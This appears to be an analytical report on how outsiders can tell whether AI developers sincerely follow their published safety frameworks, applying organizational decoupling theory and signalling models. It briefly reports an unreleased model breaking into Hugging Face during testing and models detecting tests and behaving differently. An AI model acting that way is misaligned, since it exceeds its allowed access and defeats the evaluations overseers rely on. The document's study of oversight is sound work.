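# Symbolic and Substantive Adoption of AI Safety Frameworks: Methods for Detecting Insincere Policy Change

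## What AI safety frameworks are and why their sincerity is hard to judge

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and how it will limit the dangers it finds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management of this kind as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

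Suppose two developers each publish the sentence "If one of our models can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will not release it until we have adequate safeguards." The managers at the first company mean it, have set money aside for the safeguards, and would give up a quarter's sales if the work ran late. The managers at the second copied the sentence because customers and legislators expected one, and they do not intend to delay a launch for it. As long as no model comes near that ability, both companies act much the same way, publishing the document, running some tests and releasing their products. Someone who has only the documents cannot tell the companies apart, and also having their release history may not help.

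Companies have long made promises of uncertain sincerity about executive pay, share buybacks and carbon emissions, and sociologists and economists have developed methods for checking them. How well those methods work for AI depends on what a safety framework commits a developer to and how much of the developer's conduct an outsider can observe.

### What the documents contain

A framework starts with a list of risk domains. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and some developers add mass manipulation or models that deceive their makers. For each domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require new protections. It then promises evaluations, which test how close a model is to a threshold. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so in the better frameworks the developer also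 promises elicitation, a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do.

Frameworks also describe safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can do with the model, for example through filters that block dangerous requests. Finally, the governance provisions set out who makes decisions, who oversees the decision-makers, and how the text can be changed.

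Not every framework has every part. By METR's count, all twelve cover safeguards at release, accountability and updating the policy. Nine have capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven discuss elicitation. We can learn little from this count about how strong each part is. For example, METR includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, among the nine with thresholds, though the passage it quotes for xAI concerns thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

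Even the most established frameworks have gaps. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five of them with international risk management standards. The frameworks often don't state how the developer defines risk, why it chose its thresholds, or how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also say little or nothing about whether the officers in charge will get enough resources. That last omission matters here because we would expect our two imaginary companies to differ in money and staff. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), an advocacy group's comparative rating of developers, finds that the leading companies have fuller frameworks than before, but that some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

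### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a protective measure if a model reaches a stated capability. These commitments spare a developer from paying for heavy protection before the danger exists, and they let people who disagree about when the danger will arrive agree on what to do when it does.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a biological and chemical threshold, which METR reproduces. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could manage with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If tests show that a model has reached this level, OpenAI must apply appropriate security controls during development and, before release,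 safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A higher level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without a person. At that level, OpenAI must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

These conditions can be met. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

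But the commitment is looser than the phrase "if-then" suggests. The developer's own staff decide what counts as "meaningful" help and when safeguards "sufficiently" minimize a risk. Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax a commitment under stated conditions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that has crossed a misuse threshold to go ahead once its weights have the recommended level of security, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground for such an assessment is that the security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. When Google weighs the remaining risk of a release, it may also consider whether equally capable models with few protections are already public.

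A sensible argument for this clause is that holding back one more model may prevent little harm if a rival has already released something as dangerous. A sincere developer would want the clause for that reason, but an insincere one would want it too, so it is hard for an outsider to tell them apart by it.

### The main frameworks and their versions

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated public list with a note on most changes, and as of December 2, 2026, the newest entry was Version 3.4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page has a similar list. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its framework, most of which dates to December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that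 it was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices.

The lists of dangers have also changed. Google DeepMind (2024) began with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and later added deception by models and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion, which was one of its risk categories in METR's March 2025 survey but not in the December edition. Meta announced the second version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI (2025) published a draft, then a finished text that August and a version for California's new law in December. Another version followed the next summer (xAI, 2026).

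| Developer and framework | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | Sept 19, 2023 | First published framework |
| | 2.0 | Oct 15, 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations, six months instead of three |
| | 2.1 and 2.2 | March 31 and May 14, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; narrower security standard for insider threats |
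| | 3.0 | Feb 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| | 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2 to July 8, 2026 | Among other edits, a clearer AI research threshold and a larger role for outside reviewers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | Dec 2023 | Scores from low to critical; no release above medium after safeguards |
| | 2 | April 2025 | High and Critical thresholds; persuasion dropped |
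| | Rewrite | Announced Aug 18, 2026 | No successor seems to have appeared by early December |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Critical capability levels in four domains |
| | 2.0 | Feb 4, 2025 | Adds models that deceive their developers |
| | 3.0 | Sept 22, 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; fuller risk assessment |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Adds lower "tracked" levels; higher recommended security |
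| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 | Early 2025 | Covers cyber, chemical and biological risks |
| | 2 | April 8, 2026 | Adds loss of control and a public report for each frontier release |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, later Frontier AI Framework | Draft | Feb 2025 | Covers only models not yet in development |
| | First finished text | Aug 20, 2025 | Covers Grok models generally |
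| | Revision | Dec 30, 2025 | Complies with California's transparency law |
| | Revision | June 30, 2026 | Uses terms from the EU's code of practice |

Readers can learn little from the dates of these revisions alone. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions of Google's framework in 23 months. A company might revise that often because it is learning or because it changes its rules whenever they become inconvenient. It can also be hard to tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework. In Version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures in an accompanying table. In the matching sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only the measures in the table. Yet the same revision makes named officers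 responsible for the decisions and commits Meta to publishing its test results and its reasons for each release. Anthropic's Version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute called a "walk-back" on pausing, has caused a much longer argument of the same kind.

### Whether a policy was meant, followed or effective

Symbolic adoption means adopting a policy for the approval it brings, with little or no effect on conduct. Substantive adoption means adopting a policy and letting it change decisions, spending or behaviour. Only the first definition includes motive, so a company that publishes a framework to please legislators has still adopted it substantively if its engineers take it seriously and delay a launch because of it.

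People who ask whether a framework is "real" tend to combine three questions that are better kept separate: whether the developer intended to follow it, whether the developer did follow it, and whether it worked.

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a developer meant a policy, and intentions can differ within a company or change after the policy is published. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the developer followed it. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, but the finished text is dated six months later. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy lists several lapses, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is hard to read as proof of bad faith. A company that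 adopted its policy purely for show would have little reason to look for such lapses or publish them. However, Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations, so a future delay of the same size would not break the rules.

A developer can only break a promise that rules something out. When xAI lists procedures it "may utilize", it complies whether or not it uses them. A perfect compliance record under a policy like that is no evidence of sincerity.

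A policy's effectiveness is separate from its sincerity and implementation, because a developer can sincerely adopt a policy, carry it out fully and still fail to prevent harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, and reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past them about half the time. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release may miss a dangerous ability. A policy's success may also depend on competitors' actions. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers took similar ones.

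It is easy to confuse whether a safety framework works, whether a company follows it, and whether the company means it. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If that explanation is accurate, OpenAI misjudged the model's capabilities. This is strong evidence against the effectiveness of its precautions at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether it meant its framework. To know whether OpenAI followed the framework, one would need to see what staff had concluded about the model before the test began.

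### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can read the frameworks and, for some developers, marked-up copies that show each change. They can see which models a company releases and when. They can also read system cards and similar reports, which describe the tests a developer ran on a model and the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one model against the company's capability levels, domain by domain, with separate sections on testing by independent groups. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, also covers unreleased models. But each developer largely chooses how much to disclose, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and may summarize or remove material to protect trade secrets or security.

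Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a policy affects a company's decisions. They do not attend the meetings where someone argues for a delay and wins or loses. They rarely learn that a company considered training a model and decided against it. They cannot tell that a launch would have happened a month earlier without the framework, or that staff repeated a test until it produced a convenient result.

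Even basic facts about staffing can remain disputed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. A reader with only these two statements cannot tell which is correct.

Outsiders usually learn of a company's restraint from the company's own announcements. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The source was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The public record therefore includes the sacrifices companies announce, but developers get no credit for quietly holding a model back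 and no blame for quietly skipping a step.

A few auditors now have more access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. So a company and a reviewer with unusual access could look at much the same evidence and still disagree about whether the condition in an if-then commitment had been met.

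## Why organizations adopt policies they do not carry out

An organization can benefit from a policy that nobody follows. Meyer and Rowan (1977) built a general theory around this observation in *Institutionalized Organizations*, and most later research on insincere policies starts from it. Their colleagues usually explained departments, job titles and written procedures as tools for coordinating complicated work. But researchers who studied actual organizations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented, and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organizations kept adding such formal structure when it did so little to organize the work.

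### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professional training and public opinion create shared beliefs about what a proper organization should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking whether the practices work in the case at hand. Such a myth can be true, and some began as practices that worked well somewhere.

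An organization that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning that it is generally accepted as proper and responsible. Legitimacy brings funding, loans, willing staff and some protection when things go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a building's owner needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, a company commissions an economic analysis of a plan, which perhaps nobody reads. The analysis reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can use it to show that they acted prudently. A safety framework could likewise reassure an AI developer's investors and help its managers defend their conduct if something goes wrong.

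General rules can be a poor fit for particular work. A bus company, for example, may have to run a required route with hardly any passengers. Rules from different sources also conflict. A manager who enforced all of them would run the organization badly, but openly rejecting them would lose it outside support. Even promising reform has a drawback, because it admits that the present arrangements are inadequate.

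So organizations tend to keep the policy but separate it from daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does or achieves. Managers hand the work to professionals without supervising them closely, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting figures on results. For example, hospitals promise treatment rather than cures, and Meyer and Rowan claim that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates.

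A serious inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice, so the organization keeps inspections rare or turns them into a formality. Outsiders often cooperate. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments accept credentials and broad goals at face value, partly because this keeps the relationship more stable than constant checking would. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan write that this confidence "is in no way fraudulent". Employees who are committed to the organization's public image often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The paper takes no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

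Meyer and Rowan presented propositions for others to test, but no new data. They expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal policies but different practices. If they are right, we can learn very little about whether companies follow their frameworks from the features that METR found in all twelve.

They also expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders have trouble judging what an organization produces. Customers can judge an AI model's usefulness within minutes. Safety work is harder to judge because its aim is to prevent disasters, and a careless company may also go years without one.

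### Policies that people carry out and that still fail

A policy can also fail after people have faithfully carried it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not carry out a policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they carry it out but it does not achieve its stated purpose. They argue that researchers had overlooked means–ends decoupling even though it was becoming the more common of the two. They attribute its growth to society's increasing demands for accountability and transparency. An organization under scrutiny can't easily ignore its own policy, so it implements the policy even if nobody knows whether it works.

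*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews sixty articles and finds policy–practice decoupling where nobody monitors a policy, evaluates it or punishes violations. Means–ends decoupling occurs where organizations implement and evaluate their policies but the link between the activity and the outcome is unclear. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made a substantial effort to monitor and remedy child labour among its suppliers, including local training. Many years later, this system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

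*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that the measures used to make organizations comply with a standard can also make the standard less likely to achieve its goals. The paper discusses voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on fish and timber. Wijen calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what adopters do, trace effects to causes, and measure results. Cheating is easy in such a field, so the people who write a standard make its rules concrete and uniform and attach strong incentives to compliance. But rigid rules are badly suited to complicated and varied problems and leave adopters little room for judgement. The argument is conceptual, and Wijen notes that studies of what these standards achieve have conflicting results.

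AI safety is opaque in three respects. Outsiders see little of what developers do, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard prevented a disaster, and the harms are too rare to measure statistically. We should therefore expect some means–ends decoupling, in which developers follow their frameworks fully without achieving the safety those frameworks are meant to provide.

A developer with an honest and competent team may run every biological weapons test on schedule and still learn little. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or the questions may measure textbook knowledge when the danger lies in practical help with laboratory work. Readers of a framework would have trouble noticing either failure because, as Ziosi and colleagues found, the link between test results and harm is missing.

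Safeguards can fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers often get past them, so a developer can install every filter it promised and still be vulnerable. An auditor who checked only for compliance would miss this weakness.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals that faced similar outside pressure but differed in the size of the gap between their policies and their practices. They used 81 interviews with managers and outside advisers and 70 documents. The two companies with narrow gaps, a mining company and a water utility, studied local conditions and changed their practices to suit. The two with wide gaps, another mining company and a tobacco company, concentrated on making practices the same everywhere. Four cases can't establish a cause, and the researchers judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries perceived. Still,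 the finding is a problem for outside monitors, because experimentation is harder to check than consistency. A developer that redesigns its tests for each model may learn more about the danger than one that repeats a fixed list, but its testing is much harder to audit.

Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make organizations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and divert resources from their core goals. The frequent revisions of safety frameworks could be a sign of such decoupling, or of a young field learning quickly. Finding out whether paperwork is displacing useful safety work would require records of how safety staff spend their time.

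### Faking and muddling through

In the original theory, organizations decouple policy from practice with the tacit consent of nearly everyone involved. Some later researchers were less charitable. Westphal and Zajac, for example, linked unimplemented share buybacks to powerful chief executives. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) investigates when such a gap is deliberate.

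Researchers studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, matching each firm with one or two similar firms from the same industry. All 17 had adopted policies on corporate social responsibility, meaning social and environmental duties beyond what the law requires. In each group, at least one firm carried out its policies consistently and at least one did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. To judge implementation, they examined whether social goals affected the firm's targets, its managers' appraisals, its strategic decisions and its daily operations.

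They also measured information asymmetry, meaning how much better insiders know a firm's conduct than outsiders do. They asked outsiders to score firms' social performance from 1 to 10 and compared the answers with scores from Innovest, a rating agency with more objective data. Where outsiders consistently rated firms more favorably than Innovest did, firms could more easily hide poor conduct. The researchers found the most asymmetry in banking and food, and little in chemicals, where emissions data are public.

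Crilly and colleagues then found two combinations of conditions that went together with decoupling. In one, firms pretended to carry out their policies when they could hide their conduct and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risks and costs. The three firms that fit this description were a food company, an energy company and a mining company. An executive at the energy company described its approach as "I do things well and I tell them even better." All three firms had placed their social responsibility staff in communications or corporate relations.

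Firms carried out their policies inconsistently when their managers disagreed about what the firm owed society and outsiders made conflicting demands. This happened at two technology companies and a chemicals company, even though they could hide little from outsiders. Headquarters did not intend to deceive anyone, but it left much of the implementation to regional or business units, which interpreted the policy differently or never learned how to apply it. A representative of an environmental group who had visited one firm's Chinese factories said that even headquarters staff knew too little about conditions there.

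Another food company could have hidden just as much but carried out its policies consistently, so information asymmetry alone did not produce faking. Its managers saw business opportunities in good conduct and wanted to work closely with outside groups, which are wary of helping any company when they can't tell which ones behave well. Secrecy in AI may work similarly, giving sincere developers a reason to offer outsiders access even though it helps insincere ones hide what they do. Anthropic's decision to show METR unpublished material would fit that pattern, although a company might also do this for appearances.

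Only three firms in the study fit each description, and the two combinations together covered just over half of the decoupling in the sample. The data also come from a single period, so they can't establish causation. A bigger problem for this report is that the researchers learned about motives by interviewing executives, which few people who study AI developers can do. They also measured information asymmetry for whole industries, so every AI developer would get the same figure. A more useful measure would compare the score that public raters give each developer with the score from an auditor who has seen its internal records.

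### Keeping the practice and avoiding the policy

Organizations sometimes do more than they promise. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, considers practices that outsiders can observe. An organization can't easily pretend to follow these practices, but it can choose not to write them into a formal policy. A formal policy raises expectations, so without one the organization is freer to change or drop the practice later.

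Desai tested this idea using a national panel of American police agencies' policies on community policing. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have formal policies on them, but this link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. Desai found no evidence that powerful outside groups could push agencies to adopt policies faster as the practices spread.

A researcher who counts policies will misjudge such organizations. In the study by Crilly and colleagues, the only firm that had not joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of responsible conduct, was one of the best at implementation. (Nothing suggests that it stayed out to keep its options open.)

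OpenAI, which has adopted newer safety practices without yet codifying them in a framework, may be an example of this reverse decoupling. The company may want to stay free to drop those practices, or it may be slow to finish a difficult document. If the framework it eventually publishes includes the easy practices but omits the ones that can delay a launch, the first explanation is more likely.

### One promise and several kinds of gap

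Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, outside experts will spend two weeks trying to bypass the safeguards meant to keep its model from helping with biological weapons.

Managers who are faking compliance might set a launch date that leaves outside experts three days to test the model, then describe this as "extensive external testing". The best evidence would be a record of what the managers knew at the time, such as the launch calendar or a tester's request for more time and the reply.

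In a disorganized company, the main product team might give the experts their full two weeks while the team behind a coding tool believes the rule doesn't apply to it. An investigator would find that compliance varied by team and that headquarters hadn't known. The direction of the errors might also help distinguish disorganization from faking. Confused people should sometimes test too much, whereas a faker's lapses always bring the launch forward. But people with a deadline also skip steps without planning to deceive anyone, so the company's response to a lapse is probably better evidence. By that standard, Anthropic's published review of its first-year lapses looks more like disorganization than faking.

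Checking whether a developer kept to its testing schedule would not reveal means–ends decoupling, in which a policy is carried out but does not achieve its purpose. The experts could get their two weeks of testing before every release, and the developer could fix what they find, but an amateur could still bypass the safeguards a week after release. Detecting this requires measuring the outcome the policy is meant to change, independently of the policy's text. The success rate of attackers whom the developer did not choose would be a good measure.

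Finally, a developer might invite the experts before every release without promising to do so anywhere. Outsiders can find this gap from public documents alone, by comparing the tests described in system cards with those promised in the framework, but they would still have to guess the reason for it.

### A rule that the developers wrote themselves

Meyer and Rowan mostly describe organizations that adopt what society already expects of them. Anthropic doesn't quite fit that description, because it published the first safety framework months before the Seoul commitments.

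Meyer and Rowan account for such cases by pointing out that powerful organizations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone. Car makers, for example, tried to influence public opinion, legal standards and court rulings on what counts as an adequate car, and their rivals then had to compete under those rules. Safety frameworks have followed a similar path. One company invented them, rivals published their own, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same, and California's law then made them partly a legal requirement.

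The argument about outside pressure applies most directly to later adopters. It helps explain why frameworks spread, but we need other evidence to learn why Anthropic wrote the first one. The public may have wanted some sign of responsibility and the framework supplied it, but a defender of the theory could say the same about almost any voluntary document, and the theory would then be hard to disprove. Writing the first framework doesn't prove sincerity either, since a company that writes its own rule can choose one that it will find easy to meet.

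The theory also fits AI developers poorly because Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to avoid inspecting organizations closely, whereas METR and the Future of Life Institute examine developers closely and publish what they find. An insincere AI developer would be protected mostly by outsiders' inability to see inside it, which is closer to the situation of the fakers that Crilly and colleagues studied.

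### Inability and ambition

Decoupling can result from ordinary failure as well as hypocrisy. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) recognize that an organization may not implement a policy because it lacks either the will or the capacity. They interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some nonprofits lack the skills or knowledge to use such tools, so a small charity may leave its plan unused without having deceived anyone.

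A company may also fall short of its policy because it promised more than it could yet do in order to push itself, and it may take years to catch up. At one bank in the study by Crilly and colleagues, managers had the same outlook as those at firms that implement their policies, but the bank's record was mediocre. It had adopted its policy in 2004, well after the other firms, and later ratings suggest that it improved. Researchers who looked only at its record at the time of the interviews could easily have concluded that its adoption was insincere.

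A gap between a company's policy and its practice may come from inability or ambition rather than pretence, and we can often check whether either explains it better. If the company is ambitious, the gap should shrink over time, and we would expect the company to be open about how far it still has to go. If it is unable, its failures should be concentrated in the hard tasks. Inability could explain a failure to protect a model's weights from a determined intelligence service, which perhaps nobody knows how to do, but not a large developer's failure to give its testers another week.

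Capacity is also partly a choice. A company that promises elaborate safeguards but assigns two people to build them lacks capacity because its managers decided not to pay for it. This is why it matters that most frameworks contain almost nothing about resources.

Outsiders' response to a gap between policy and practice should depend on its cause. Companies that are muddling through may need clearer instructions and a shared view of what the policy is for. Public pressure may restrain companies that are faking, but Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigning can also lead executives to think only about reducing risk, so that they obey the letter of the rules and spend their money on politics.

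It is harder to decide how long to wait before doubting a company's excuse. In a government agency that Tilcsik studied, whether the gap between policy and practice lasted depended partly on the leaders' ideology. AI developers also release new models so often that a company may close one gap just as its next release creates another. One way around this is to track one simple promise across several releases, such as how many days outside testers get. If that number stays low while the company's staff and revenue multiply, inability becomes a poor explanation.

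## When a promise carries information

Tracking one promise across several releases takes years. A legislator who must soon decide how closely to supervise a developer would like to know what can be learned from the promise on the day it appears. Economists have modeled what a listener can learn from a promise that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, and how that changes when it does require one.

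### What free messages can convey

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send, binds no one and contains claims the listener cannot verify. It can still be useful. People sensibly follow a friend's advice about a restaurant, for example, because the friend wants them to eat well. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

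In their model, a sender knows a fact and a receiver must act without knowing it. Suppose the sender is an AI developer and the receiver is a legislator. The developer knows its own level of care, m, on a scale from 0 (it would never delay a product) to 1 (it would accept any loss to prevent harm). The legislator knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the developer's statement, she chooses a level of trust, y, on the same scale. She wants y to match m, but the developer wants slightly more trust than it deserves. The extra amount is its bias, b. The legislator's payoff is −(y − m)² and the developer's is −(y − m − b)².

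With b = 0.05, a developer at 0.40 would like a trust level of 0.45. If the legislator believed exact figures, the developer would claim 0.45. She would learn to subtract 0.05 from every claim, developers would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Broad categories can still be informative, because a developer that claims the next category up may get far more trust than it wants.

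The legislator responds to each message by setting its trust at the average care of the developers who send it, which is the midpoint of their range. A developer on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between their messages, so its preferred trust level, the boundary plus b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b.

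With b = 0.05, each category is 0.2 wider than the last. Three categories have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13 and the boundaries fall near 0.13 and 0.47. As a check, a developer at 0.47 wants a trust level of 0.52. The middle message gets it 0.30 and the top message 0.73, and both miss by about 0.22. A fourth category won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. In general, N categories fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so at b = 0.25 even two don't fit.

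| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Boundaries | Share of developers sending the most flattering message | Legislator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 26% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between trust and true care. These figures are the best case, because the model also always has a solution in which the legislator ignores everything. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) is a tutorial on the model and on how the loss of information depends on the bias.

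When b = 0.05, more than half of all developers say the equivalent of "we take safety very seriously", so the legislator can't tell a middling developer from an excellent one. She learns most from unflattering statements, such as Anthropic's published list of its own lapses.

### Vague wording

Under the model, even a careful developer may use broad phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", because its readers would discount anything more exact. However, Crawford and Sobel describe what a listener can conclude from a message, which need not depend on how precise the wording is. If a developer writes that it will delay a dangerous model by exactly 90 days, and nobody can check or enforce this, the number adds no information. Indices that score cheap talk by how vague the language is therefore measure only part of the problem.

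A developer's bias also depends on the subject. It would lose a valuable asset if someone stole its model's weights, so it wants much the same thing as the legislator on security, and she can take its warnings about theft fairly seriously. Their interests differ more on whether a finished product is safe enough to sell, so she has less reason to trust what the developer says about that.

The model's assumption that a careless developer wants only a little more trust than it deserves is probably too favorable to developers. Of the two imaginary companies that published the same sentence about biological weapons, the insincere one wants customers and legislators to mistake it for the sincere one. If every developer, however careless, wants as much trust as possible, they will all use whatever words earn the most trust, and free messages will convey nothing.

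### Spence's condition

In 1973, Michael Spence studied a similar problem in the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. A degree can distinguish the able applicants if less able people find it harder to earn, even if the course teaches nothing useful. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on measuring greenwashing, applies the same condition to companies' environmental claims. A signal must be so much harder for a bad company to send than for a good one that imitation isn't worthwhile.

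For a safety promise to carry information, an insincere developer must lose more from the act that signals its commitment than it gains from people believing the signal, and a sincere developer must lose no more than it gains.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to each of the two companies. Writing a framework costs $2 million, so both write one. Delaying a dangerous model for three months would lose either company $150 million in sales, but preventing the harm is worth $80 million to the sincere company. Its net cost is $70 million, less than the value of the reputation, so it delays. The insincere company would bear the full $150 million cost, so it releases the model on time, which makes the delay a reliable signal of sincerity in this case.

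If the reputation were worth $200 million, the insincere company would delay too, and outsiders would learn nothing from the delay. So outsiders need to compare what a company gave up with what the reputation is worth to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share offering laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a reputation for safety supported even one per cent of that, it would be worth $20 billion, and an insincere company in the same position could afford very expensive gestures.

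### Five acts under the same test

Publishing a safety framework is not good evidence that a developer is sincere. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* classes endorsing a voluntary framework and publishing a net-zero pledge as costless signals, and contrasts them with rebuilding an industrial process. Once most large developers have a framework, though, the lack of one may be informative.

Security is expensive and the money is hard to recover, but even an insincere developer has a commercial reason to pay for it, since a thief who copies the model's weights gets the product. Spending that protects only the public is better evidence of sincerity. One example is a filter that blocks questions about weapons but also annoys paying biologists. Outsiders would need figures that separate the two kinds of spending, which developers rarely publish.

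Delaying a release can pass the test, as in the example, provided the developer chose the delay and was harmed by it. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. That delay is no evidence either way about Anthropic's sincerity, because the company had no choice. OpenAI did choose to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But it did so after its models had broken into outside systems, when a reputation for caution was unusually valuable to it. A delay may also do the developer little harm if the product has other faults to fix or if no rival is close behind.

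Admitting outside evaluators who have the right to publish is a better signal than most. Even a careful developer has to commit staff time, accept some risk of leaks and perhaps face a few embarrassing findings, but a developer that skips its own tests also risks public exposure. Most of this difference depends on the right to publish, so a developer that can suppress the report sends a much weaker signal. The developer can also weaken the signal by choosing a friendly evaluator, keeping worrying projects out of scope, or letting the evaluator understand that harsh findings will end the arrangement. METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted METR's review made quiet suppression harder.

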